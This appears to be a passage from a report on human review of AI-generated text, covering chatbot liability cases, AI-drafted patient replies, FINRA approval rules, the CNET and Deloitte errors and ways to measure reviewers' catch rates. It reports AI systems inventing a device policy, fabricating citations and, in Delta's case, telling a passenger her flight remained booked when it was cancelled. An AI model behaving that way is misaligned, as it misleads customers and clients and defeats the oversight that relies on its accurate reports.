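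A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a German court has since rejected a similar defence. DLA Piper (2026) describes a case in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm about Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors who perform beauty treatments. Its chatbot had falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The court held the doctors responsible for the chatbot's claims, whatever data the company had used to train it, and banned the claims. A consumer organisation brought the case under a law on misleading advertising, so the case didn't depend on a customer having lost money.

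A Chinese court sided with the developer in a different case. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a user surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about a university and got the wrong location for its main campus. The chatbot then offered to bet 100,000 yuan that it was right. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the offer did not express any legal intent. The ruling seems sensible, but it does little to help an airline, because Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, while Liang asked a general chatbot about someone else's university. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that customers can reasonably rely on a support chatbot because it has the company's branding and an official role.

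### An invented policy and a cancelled flight

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool, were being logged out when they switched devices. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam", a chatbot. The reply, according to eWeek, described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

The user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions, though nobody seems to have counted the cancellations. Cursor issued a correction three hours later, according to CX Network. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised and refunded the user. The real cause of the logouts appears to have been a bug that affected slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

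Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, Cursor's AI support agent, Sam, answered by email, so an employee could have read the reply first. An employee who knew the product would probably have noticed the invented policy and might also have found the bug sooner. Cursor now labels AI replies to support emails. This is more honest than using the name "Sam", but customers still can't tell from the label whether a policy in the reply exists.

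Chatbots that can take actions may also misreport the result. In August 2026, Colleen McCarthy wanted to cancel only the outbound flight on a return ticket between New York and Los Angeles that she had bought with air miles. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* reports that Delta's AI Concierge told her that her flight home "remains booked". The refund receipt she posted shows that Delta had cancelled both flights. She wrote that customer service couldn't help and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home.

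This account rests on one passenger's posts, so it is weaker evidence than a tribunal ruling. The travel blog guesses that the reservation system cancelled the whole ticket while the language model described what McCarthy had asked for. If so, an employee who read only the confirmation would have approved it. Delta could avoid such errors by producing confirmations directly from the booking record and asking the passenger to accept any new price before cancelling anything. The blog adds that human airline agents have made the same mistake.

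### What can replace approval

The safest chatbot selects from answers that staff have already written and checked. It can't make up a one-device policy, because staff never wrote one. It can still select the wrong answer, and a mistake in an approved answer will reach everyone who asks. So someone should compare each answer with the company's other pages on the subject. That comparison would have exposed Air Canada's contradiction.

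A chatbot that reads approved pages and then writes its own answer is riskier, because it may add something the pages don't contain. Instructing it not to add anything is only a written policy. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a chatbot that explains patients' own test results. It was instructed to use only those results and never invent any. Of the patients who answered the survey, 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. But apart from some initial accuracy checks, nobody logged the answers or reviewed them systematically, so the study can't show how often the chatbot was wrong.

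The second substitute is to hand certain topics to staff. The electricity supplier's chatbot could answer questions about opening hours but pass on any message about refunds, complaints or medical equipment. It has to pass these on even if the customer doesn't ask for a person, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask.

Some messages must be handed over to staff because of what the customer has written. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* notes that a customer who disputes a charge in a chat may have started a legal process. If the message never reaches the right department, the company could miss a deadline even when all the chatbot's answers were correct. Wrong answers can also break the law. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has repeatedly found that giving customers inaccurate information can be an unfair, deceptive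 or abusive practice.

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609 will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers ask for a person. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, customers must be able to make the request through the company's website during business hours, and the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day. It must also tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. The bill defined a customer service agent as a human being, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*, so a second chatbot would not count.

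PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $5,000 per violation, while the bill tracker GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives it as $10,000. Software companies are also adapting. Zendesk, for example, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, so its clients have one less reason to keep a customer talking to the chatbot.

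The law would probably not have helped Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt the chatbot. Moffatt phoned Air Canada that day to ask how large the discount would be, but the tribunal had no evidence that the employee said whether passengers could claim it afterwards.

Sampling transcripts can find errors that neither the company nor its customers suspected. Suppose the supplier's chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day and gets 1% of them wrong. An employee who reads 50 at random each day has about a 40% chance of seeing a wrong answer on the first day and a 92% chance within five days, assuming she recognises every error. By the end of the fifth day, about 100 customers have received wrong answers. The supplier therefore needs to keep every transcript so that it can search for other customers who got the same wrong answer.

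AI can help with this kind of monitoring. Since the test in San Diego, the chatbot's vendor has begun running thousands of simulated conversations with AI-generated patients. An AI grader scores the answers, and people periodically check the grader's work. This covers far more conversations than staff could read, though real patients may ask questions that nobody thought to simulate.

The last substitute is to honour what the chatbot promised. Air Canada could have settled Moffatt's claim for about C$650 and avoided the tribunal fee, the staff time and years of bad publicity. If the supplier's 20 wrong answers a day cost £50 each to honour, the supplier would pay £1,000 a day, compared with £6,000 to check all 2,000 answers for six minutes each. It could refuse absurd promises, such as the bet in Hangzhou, and honour any that a reasonable customer would believe.

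Paying also gives the company a reason to fix the chatbot, although insurance could weaken that reason. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London now offers cover for court claims over faulty AI products. But customers who never notice an error won't claim, and a refund won't undo the harm to someone who followed dangerous advice about a ventilator. The supplier should have the chatbot pass that kind of question to a person.

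### Drafts that doctors approve

Health care has the best field data on staff-approved replies because medical record systems keep access logs. The main finding is that approving drafts has saved little or no time.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 doctors at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The doctors sent 919 replies and started 58% of them from a draft written by GPT-4. More than half of the replies that started from a draft kept less than a tenth of it, measured by matching words, and only about a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth.

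| Median | Blank reply | Draft, mostly discarded | Draft, partly or fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of reply | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

The medians for reading and writing don't add up to the median total. Doctors who used the draft wrote faster, but reading it first took up nearly all the time they saved. The difference between 153 and 157 seconds could easily be due to chance. The doctors also chose when to use a draft, so the replies in each column may have differed in difficulty.

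Drafts also saved no significant time on replies in the San Diego pilot, where doctors spent longer reading and sent longer replies (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). The pilot examined 10,679 replies and had a comparison group of 70 doctors without access to the drafts.

At the New York health system where staff used 19.4% of the drafts, better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* also reports that drafts shortened patients' wait for a reply by 6.76%, even though staff needed slightly more steps to send one. The shorter wait benefits patients, but it doesn't show that staff spent less time working.

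Drafts may make the work less tiring without making it faster. In another study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, staff spent as long on messages as before, but their workload and exhaustion scores fell significantly.

A more recent analysis explains why drafts can take so much editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with doctors' own replies and found that the drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. One patient, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux, complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

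Adapting the models to individual doctors reduced the estimated editing by 26%. Tim Burdick, a doctor who worked on the study, said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors need to edit less than 30% of it. The researchers have not yet measured how long the editing takes, so the study doesn't show whether newer models have started to save time.

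The amount of editing is also a poor measure of safety, since some doctors in Biro's simulation edited a faulty draft and still left the error in. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not count errors in the replies that patients received. They treat the 58% adoption rate as a sign of safe use, but doctors could have chosen those drafts for their convenience rather than their accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also describe a simulation in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors missed two-thirds of the dangerous drafts, as they did with the faulty ones in Biro's simulation, nearly 5% of the messages would get a dangerous reply. The rate in practice is almost certainly much lower, because most messages are less risky, models have improved and doctors discard many drafts. At one health system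 in the review, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

The test suggested for refund letters would work here too. Another doctor could check a random sample of sent replies against the patients' records without knowing which replies began as AI drafts. This would also show whether drafts help doctors remember things they would otherwise leave out, which usage rates and editing times don't measure.

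### Can a team approve 2,000 messages a day?

Suppose ten customer-service staff each spend six hours a day handling a combined 2,000 messages. They have an average of 108 seconds per message, which is less than the Dutch doctors' median of 153 seconds. A median also understates the average when a few messages take very long.

At £30 an hour, approving every message would require:

| Time for each check | Staff for one approval | Staff for two approvals | Cost per day, one or two |
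|---|---|---|---|
| 153 seconds | 15 | 29 | £2,550 or £5,100 |
| 6 minutes | 34 | 67 | £6,000 or £12,000 |
| 20 minutes | 112 | 223 | £20,000 or £40,000 |

The team of ten therefore can't properly review every message even once. If each message needed two approvals, each reviewer would have 54 seconds, about as long as the Dutch doctors spent reading before they started a reply. The second reviewer would probably click "approve" without checking the message.

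Writing every reply without AI would also take 15 people, at the Dutch median of 157 seconds per reply. A company that approved every AI draft at 153 seconds each would need just as many people and would also have to pay for the software. If drafts saved 25% of the time, as Burdick's colleagues report for shorter messages, the company would need 11 people. Much larger savings require either better drafts or sending some messages without approval.

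Sorting the messages first makes the workload manageable. If 1,400 of the 2,000 are simple questions that a chatbot can answer with approved text, the team can spend six minutes on each of the other 600, which fills its 60 hours a day. A second six-minute check of the 60 riskiest would take one more person. In the refund example, a six-minute check pays for itself when a mistake costs £450. Few wrong answers about opening hours cost nearly that much, so it is reasonable to leave those questions to the chatbot. A full check of a refund letter could take 20 minutes, so the team could fully check only 180 a day even if it did nothing else.

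## Financial promotions, financial articles and paid reports

Customer-service teams can mostly decide which messages need approval, but US brokers have less choice because FINRA classifies their messages, mainly by how many people receive them and whether they promote anything.

### Which of a broker's texts need approval

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210, puts written messages into three categories:

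| Category | Who receives it | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Required, with some exceptions |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | Not required for every message |
| Institutional communication | Only institutions, such as banks and large pension plans | Not required for every message |

The approver must be a registered principal, a supervisor with a FINRA licence for the product concerned. For example, a principal licensed for mutual funds can't approve an advertisement for a business development company, a type of investment company covered by a different licence. For the other two categories, the firm needs written review procedures, staff training and follow-up checks.

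The main exception is for text that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products. A firm could therefore send 100,000 customers a model-written summary of the day's market news without a principal reading it first. The summary must still be accurate and balanced, and the firm must supervise it as it does correspondence.

Chatbot output is hard to classify under this scheme. In May 2024, FINRA said that it may belong to any of the three categories, depending on its nature and on how many people receive it. An answer to one customer about her own account is correspondence. If the chatbot gives the same sales pitch for a fund to 26 customers within 30 days, the pitch presumably becomes a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before the first customer saw it. But when the first customer gets the pitch, nobody knows whether 25 more will get it too. The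 simplest solution is to have the chatbot choose from product descriptions that a principal has already approved.

FINRA also said in 2024 that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. Its December 2025 annual report had a much longer section on generative AI than the previous year's, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). That section, FINRA's *GenAI*, creates no new requirements, but it suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people regularly check the output for errors. It also warns about AI agents that act without human approval.

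### An AI-drafted fund advertisement

Suppose a broker asks a model to write a web advertisement for an invented mutual fund:

> The Alder Fund returned 14% last year and is on course to do it again. It costs just 0.6% a year and ranks first in our own comparison of growth funds.

If the return, the cost and the ranking are all accurate, an ordinary fact-checker might object only to the forecast. But the cost is low because the fund's manager is temporarily waiving part of the fee, which would otherwise be 1.1%.

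The marketing employee first works out the category. The advertisement will appear on a public website and promotes a product, so it is a retail communication and no exception applies. She attaches the source of each figure and sends the draft to a principal licensed for mutual funds, who compares it with the fund's prospectus and with Rule 2210:

| In the draft | What the rule requires | Correction |
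|---|---|---|
| "Returned 14% last year" | Standardized returns and the maximum sales charge | Add both |
| "On course to do it again" | No predictions of performance | Delete |
| "Costs just 0.6% a year" | The full cost before any waiver | Add the 1.1%, and say how long the waiver lasts and whether it is voluntary |
| "Ranks first in our own comparison" | All material differences between the funds | Delete, or explain them and file the advertisement in advance |
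| Nothing about risk | Balanced treatment of risks and benefits | Add the risk of loss |

Of these faults, only the forecast would make a careful reader suspicious. The others are either a missing warning or true statements that need accompanying information. The principal will miss them if she only checks each figure against its source, so she also has to go through the rule's requirements one by one.

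The ranking affects the timetable. If the principal keeps it, the firm must send the advertisement and the underlying data to FINRA at least ten business days before use, and cannot publish until it has made any changes FINRA asks for. If she deletes the ranking, an established firm can publish as soon as she approves the text, and must file it within ten business days. A firm in its first year of membership must file the advertisement in advance either way.

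The firm then keeps a copy of the advertisement and records the dates of first and last use, the principal's name, the date of approval and the source of any table or chart. Rule 2210 doesn't require the prompt, the model's original draft or a note of what the principal compared. A firm could therefore meet the record-keeping requirements even if the principal approved the advertisement within seconds. Keeping the original draft as well would cost the firm almost nothing and would at least show what the principal changed.

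The firm can reuse the advertisement next quarter without filing it again if it changes only the statistics and certain factual passages, such as a description of what the market did. A model is well suited to making these updates, but the firm should check that the model changed nothing else before relying on this filing exclusion. A principal must still approve the new version.

Rule 2210 requires approval from one principal, who was the second person to work on an advertisement when an employee wrote it. If a model writes the advertisement and marketing forwards the draft unread, the principal is the only person who checks it.

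### Promotions in the UK and loans in Germany

In the UK, a business that the financial regulator has not authorised generally needs an authorised firm to approve its investment promotions. The Financial Conduct Authority's *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions* requires the authorised firm to confirm that a promotion complies with the rules before approving it. The firm must then take reasonable steps to monitor the promotion for as long as it runs, and can withdraw its approval. Lexology's *Checklist* explains that firms generally need the regulator's permission to give this approval.

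The duty to monitor is especially useful for AI text, because a crowdfunding company could have a model rewrite its web page every week. The approver could ask the company to leave the page unchanged or send each new version for approval.

An approver at another company may also know little about the product. Harper James' *FCA review puts financial promotion approvals under the spotlight* reports that the regulator found weak sign-off at some of these firms, including unsupported claims and too much reliance on templates. The review covered promotions for crowdfunding, corporate finance and "buy now, pay later" credit. The review shows that a formal duty to confirm compliance doesn't guarantee a proper check, though it gives no error rate.

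German banks have a two-person rule for lending. MaRisk, the risk-management requirements set by the supervisor BaFin, generally requires two votes in favour of a loan, one from the sales side and one from a department independent of it. Banks may accept a single vote for lending they classify as low-risk. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule covers the decision and not the text that announces it, so a marketing email with the wrong interest rate would not break it.

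### The CNET articles

Publishers of financial advice don't need a principal's approval, but some promise readers that an editor has checked the text. In November 2022, the technology news site CNET began using its own AI tool to draft personal finance explainers. It published 77, about 1% of its output over the period, under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers who clicked the byline were told that automation had generated the article and that a staff editor had "thoroughly edited and fact-checked" it, according to NUS, a university in Singapore.

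Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, wrote that editors had outlined the articles and then expanded and edited the drafts, according to Thorbecke in *Plagued with errors*. In January 2023, the website Futurism revealed how CNET was using AI and found errors in one article. CNET then audited all 77 articles and paused the tool. Guglielmo didn't say how many needed corrections, but journalists at The Verge counted 41, according to Roush (2023) in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*.

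The best-known error was in an article on compound interest, which suggested that a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3% would earn $10,300 after a year. She would earn $300. The correct balance at the end of the year is $10,300, so the mistake was in the word "earn", and an editor who checked only the multiplication might have missed it.

Guglielmo said that only a small number of the 41 articles needed substantial correction, and that others had problems such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. Some corrections replaced phrases that were too close to other publications' text. CNET said that the editor had not used its plagiarism checker properly in those cases or that the checker had missed the match, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

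The figure also doesn't show that the tool wrote worse articles than CNET's staff, since it comes with no similar audit of articles that people wrote. The tool dates from 2022, so its errors are little evidence about today's models. The case is more informative about the editors, because the CNET Money team that had published the articles as edited and fact-checked also carried out the audit. The editors may have applied a stricter standard the second time, but the audit suggests that they could have found many of the errors before publication if they had checked as carefully.

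### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it.

Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the report's sources did not exist and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors, which appears in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages. She confirmed she had written neither, though she had published a book and blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed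 to another scholar, Carolyn Adams, also appeared not to exist.

A fourth source, an article by Terry Carney, was real, but the report gave the wrong title for it. The report cited the article to support a principle of software design, but according to the journalist's message, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

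The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. In a September letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte disclosed that it had also used AI to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. It confirmed that the tools had probably contributed to the errors and acknowledged that staff had not followed its internal policy on telling the client about AI.

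AI-formatted references need review because a model asked to complete a reference must fill in whatever is missing, and it may make up a title, a page number or a whole book. The employees who approved the use of AI for "formatting" may not have realised that they were letting it write factual claims. A safer method is to export references from a library database and format them with ordinary software.

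Deloitte's staff apologised and initially told the department that the errors were limited to poorly transcribed citations. According to Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, they did not mention that AI was the cause. On 8 September, she asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had repaid it. The refund was about 22% of the original contract's value.

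Deloitte described its review of the whole report as independent, though the firm's own chief risk officer directed it. The firm delivered a new version on 26 September, with corrections to the references and the case summary. It said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

That may well be true, because much of the work concerned computer code, not legal scholarship. But if Deloitte could remove the invented sources without changing any recommendations, those sources were not supporting the recommendations, though a reader of the original report would have thought they were.

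At an assumed A$300 an hour, the refund would have paid for about 325 hours of checking, enough to spend five minutes on each of 3,900 references. Deloitte therefore had a good financial reason to check if it thought anyone was likely to notice the errors. It may have thought this unlikely, since clients rarely look up a consultant's footnotes.

A client can give the consultant more reason to check sources. The department recovered its money partly because it could tie the last payment to a report of professional quality. A stricter contract could require the consultant to provide a link or copy for every source, name the person who opened it, and disclose each use of AI. The client could then look up 20 references before paying the final instalment. Finding no errors in that sample wouldn't prove the rest were sound, but the consultant would know in advance that the client planned to check.

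### Does prior approval reduce errors?

FINRA has the most useful data on errors in approved financial text, because its staff review the advertisements that brokers must file. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives the results for 2023 to 2025:

| Filings | Number | Share that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
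| Filed before first use, by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Filed before first use, with a fund's own rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

The last two rows are included in the 4,501. A principal has to approve each item before the firm files it, so these are error rates after approval. In the largest group, qualified human reviewers approved about 17,000 advertisements that had something wrong with them. Some of the violations were only technical, but FINRA does not say how many. It also does not separate text that AI wrote from text that people wrote.

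These FINRA figures can't show how many errors the principals removed, because there is no group of unapproved advertisements to compare them with. For example, if a tenth of approved advertisements are faulty, that could mean that about 15% of drafts were faulty and principals caught a third of the faulty ones, that half were faulty and principals caught 80%, or that 10% were faulty and principals caught none.

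The figure for new firms suggests that a principal's approval is a much weaker check when the firm has little experience of the rule. New firms are also the only reason items filed before use look worse than items filed afterwards. Without them, the share of faulty items in the first group falls from 24% to about 6%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because new firms must file everything they distribute widely, while established firms file mainly text about certain products. FINRA could learn more by checking whether each new firm's error rate falls during its first year, as its principals read the review letters.

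FINRA's review often comes too late to protect the first readers. If a firm files a fund advertisement on the tenth business day after publishing it and FINRA takes another 15 business days, the average in 2025, a misleading claim can stay online for five weeks.

Prior approval does make someone responsible. Each required filing includes the principal's name, registration number and date of approval, so FINRA knows whom to ask about a false claim. This probably makes some principals read more carefully, but nobody has measured the effect on financial text.

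In July 2026, FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve most retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write its own procedures for deciding which kinds of text still need approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the writer's experience and whether the text contains performance figures. Firms that used some text without prior review would have to train staff, monitor what they published and keep evidence of both. Research reports for retail investors would still need prior review.

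FINRA's reasons include the speed and volume of AI text and the difficulty of categorizing it. FINRA also says AI tools can help review communications, provided firms vet, test and monitor the tools. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September.

The proposal fits the break-even rule because a principal who no longer has to approve harmless posts has more time to review the fund advertisement. The main argument against it is that the firm would decide how much to review, while investors would bear much of the loss from a misleading advertisement. FINRA replies that firms would remain fully responsible and that the content standards would not change. It expects no material loss of investor protection, but its data include no advertisements that went without approval.

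If the proposal takes effect, FINRA could test whether approving advertisements before use reduces violations. Routine filings wouldn't be enough for this, because a principal would still have to approve each item before the firm files it, even if customers had already been reading it for nine days. But FINRA can also demand a firm's communications for a spot check. It could ask a few large firms to assign low-risk advertisements at random to approval before use or to no approval, collect the versions that customers first saw, and have its staff count the violations without knowing which group each advertisement came from. If 10% of the approved advertisements and 15% of the others broke the rule, about 700 in each group would give FINRA an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its staff already review more than 50,000 filings a year.

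## Measuring whether review works and whether reviewers can keep up

FINRA's staff reread approved advertisements and find that many break its rule. Most organisations have no second reading, so they judge their review by counting approvals or signed checklists. These counts measure compliance with the procedure, not how many errors staff found.

Managers at nine airports told the US government's audit office that screeners learned about some new procedures from "read and sign" binders, which they signed to confirm they had read the change (GAO, *Aviation Security*). Screeners told the auditors that this did not ensure they understood how to apply the change.

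Some approval records for AI text don't include the draft. Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio. According to the digital rights group EFF, the product's log records that an officer requested a draft and signed a statement that they had reviewed it, but Axon deliberately keeps no copy of the draft. An Axon manager said that storing drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for customers. A police chief therefore can't find out how many drafts officers approved unchanged or how many errors they corrected.

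### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and checklists | Whether staff followed the procedure | Whether anyone read the text |
| Review time against length | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the text | Slow reviews by people doing something else |
| Share of drafts approved unchanged | How often reviewers intervene | Whether the drafts were good or the reviewers careless |
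| Errors reported after release | Mistakes that someone noticed | All the others |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | The share of known mistakes that reviewers find | How reviewers do with real mistakes, if the seeds are unrealistic |

At 240 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds to read, so a clerk who approves it in ten seconds hasn't read all of it.

When errors are rare, the share of drafts approved unchanged is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch them. If 2% of the electricity supplier's refund letters contain an error, a reviewer who corrects every error and changes nothing else approves 98% of the letters unchanged, while one who reads nothing approves 100%.

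Complaints are not a much better measure of whether review works. In 10,000 such letters, about 133 errors get past a reviewer who catches a third. If one affected customer in ten complains, the supplier receives about 13 complaints. If the reviewer stops checking, all 200 or so errors get through and the supplier receives about 20 complaints, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

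Seeded errors avoid this problem because the supplier knows how many there are. Suppose it seeds 20 errors and a reviewer finds 7. Her catch rate is 35%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%. A £3 review of refund letters breaks even at a 30% catch rate, so this test is too small to show whether her reviews are worth paying for. Estimating her catch rate to within five percentage points would take about 350 seeded errors. If ten similar reviewers each get 20, the supplier can estimate the team's average catch rate to within about seven points, but each reviewer's own rate remains uncertain.

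The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of the number of real errors in a batch. If the same reviewer found 14 real errors, the estimate is 40 (14 divided by 35%). Given the uncertainty in her catch rate, there could have been from 25 to 77, and even this range assumes the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones.

A reviewer who rejected every letter would catch every planted error, so the test must also count how many sound letters reviewers wrongly change. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* likewise separates screeners' decisions about harmless bags from their decisions about dangerous ones.

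Medical journals have run such tests on prose. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to each of three papers and enlisted 607 reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, or 29%. The average differed little between the papers, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. In a 1998 experiment described in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. People wrote these papers, and peer reviewers also have to judge whether the research matters, so the rates may not apply to AI drafts. But they are close to the one-third of errors that the doctors caught in Biro's simulation.

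Seeded errors must resemble real ones. Axon's Draft One can insert silly sentences into a police report, such as one about a flying squirrel, to test whether the officer reads it. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that most agencies don't want this feature. In Colorado, the Arvada and Westminster police have turned it off, while Frederick and Wheat Ridge use it, according to Westword.

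An officer who misses the squirrel plainly hasn't read the report, so the test is better than nothing. But an officer who skims will probably notice it and could still miss a subtler error. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show he is listening, which the software might record as agreement. The supplier would do better to reuse mistakes its model has actually made, such as applying an English rule to a Scottish customer.

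### False bombs in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to spot it and gets feedback on whether they did.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that screeners miss more threats when threats are rare. Projecting false threats into X-ray images makes threats less rare, and the feedback may keep screeners motivated. The results also identify screeners who need help. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks scores monthly and sends screeners below its target for more training.

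Screeners caught 88% of the fake threats at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. This may overstate how well they would find real weapons, because screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The study measured how realistic the images looked and did not test whether the method makes screeners better at finding real threats.

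Whoever runs the tests may also want good results. GAO found that some airports had not submitted complete results to the TSA's national database. In a separate TSA test, role players carry prohibited items through checkpoints. An independent contractor's tests indicated that the TSA's own results probably overstated screeners' performance, according to GAO's statement to Congress, *Aviation Security* (2016). The supplier should therefore have someone outside the review team choose the errors and score the answers.

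### When a planted error gets out

In January 2010, Slovak police hid real explosives in the luggage of a man flying to Dublin, to test airport security. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* reports the Slovak interior ministry's account that a sniffer dog found the explosives, but its handler removed only one batch before being called away, and forgot the second. Newsday instead reports that the police had planted bomb components in nine bags, and that security detected eight but missed the one with the explosives. The passenger found out when Irish police raided his home after a tip from the Slovaks.

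A planted error in a letter could reach a customer if the reviewer misses it or someone forgets to remove it. Threat image projection is safer because the bomb exists only on the screen. The supplier can do the same by showing the reviewer an altered copy of the letter while the mail system holds the original and blocks the altered copy from being sent. After she makes her decision, the software reveals the planted error and she finishes reviewing the original. The altered copy must also stay out of case notes and templates, where a colleague or a model might reuse it. For notices to customers on ventilators, it is safer to test reviewers on old notices, outside the live queue.

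### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The supplier can estimate how many errors remain, without planting any, by comparing the findings of two independent reviewers. If A finds 12 errors and B finds 9, including 6 of A's, B has found half of A's errors. B has therefore probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 18. Together the reviewers found 15, so they probably missed about 3. Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. With counts this small, anywhere from none to about seven errors could plausibly remain. The supplier can add up the counts from many letters and, according to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), loses nothing by doing so.

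Larger counts don't help if both reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose a batch contains 10 easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each finds 11 errors, and about 8.3 of them are the same. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15. The reviewers have already found about 14, so the supplier would think about one remains, when about 16 do.

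*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow for errors of different difficulty, but these versions need more reviewers. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), suitable estimates take at least four reviewers. With only two, the supplier should treat the estimate as a minimum.

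### How a queue grows

A test of the catch rate describes reviewers at the speed they worked during the test. If more drafts arrive, they may have to work faster. Naito writes the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of drafts in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time.

Suppose the supplier's reviewers have 1,200 minutes a day between them and need six minutes a letter. They can review 200 letters. If 220 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day:

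| Working days | Letters waiting | Wait for a new letter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | Half a day |
| 20 | 400 | 2 days |
| 60 | 1,200 | 6 days |
| 250 | 5,000 | 25 days |

Queues also form when reviewers can keep up on average, because letters arrive unevenly. In a standard model with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times that average six minutes, a letter waits an average of 54 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and almost ten hours if the reviewer is busy 99% of the time.

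If 220 letters arrive a day, reviewers can eliminate the backlog by spending about five and a half minutes on each letter instead of six. If 400 arrive, they can do it by spending three. They still approve every letter, so a manager who tracks only the queue and the approval count won't notice that reviews have become shorter.

Naito argues that this is how review becomes nominal. His best evidence comes from patent offices. When promotions cut the hours examiners had per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. He also argues that hiring can't keep up for long if the work grows at a compound rate. At 30% annual growth, doubling a fixed capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

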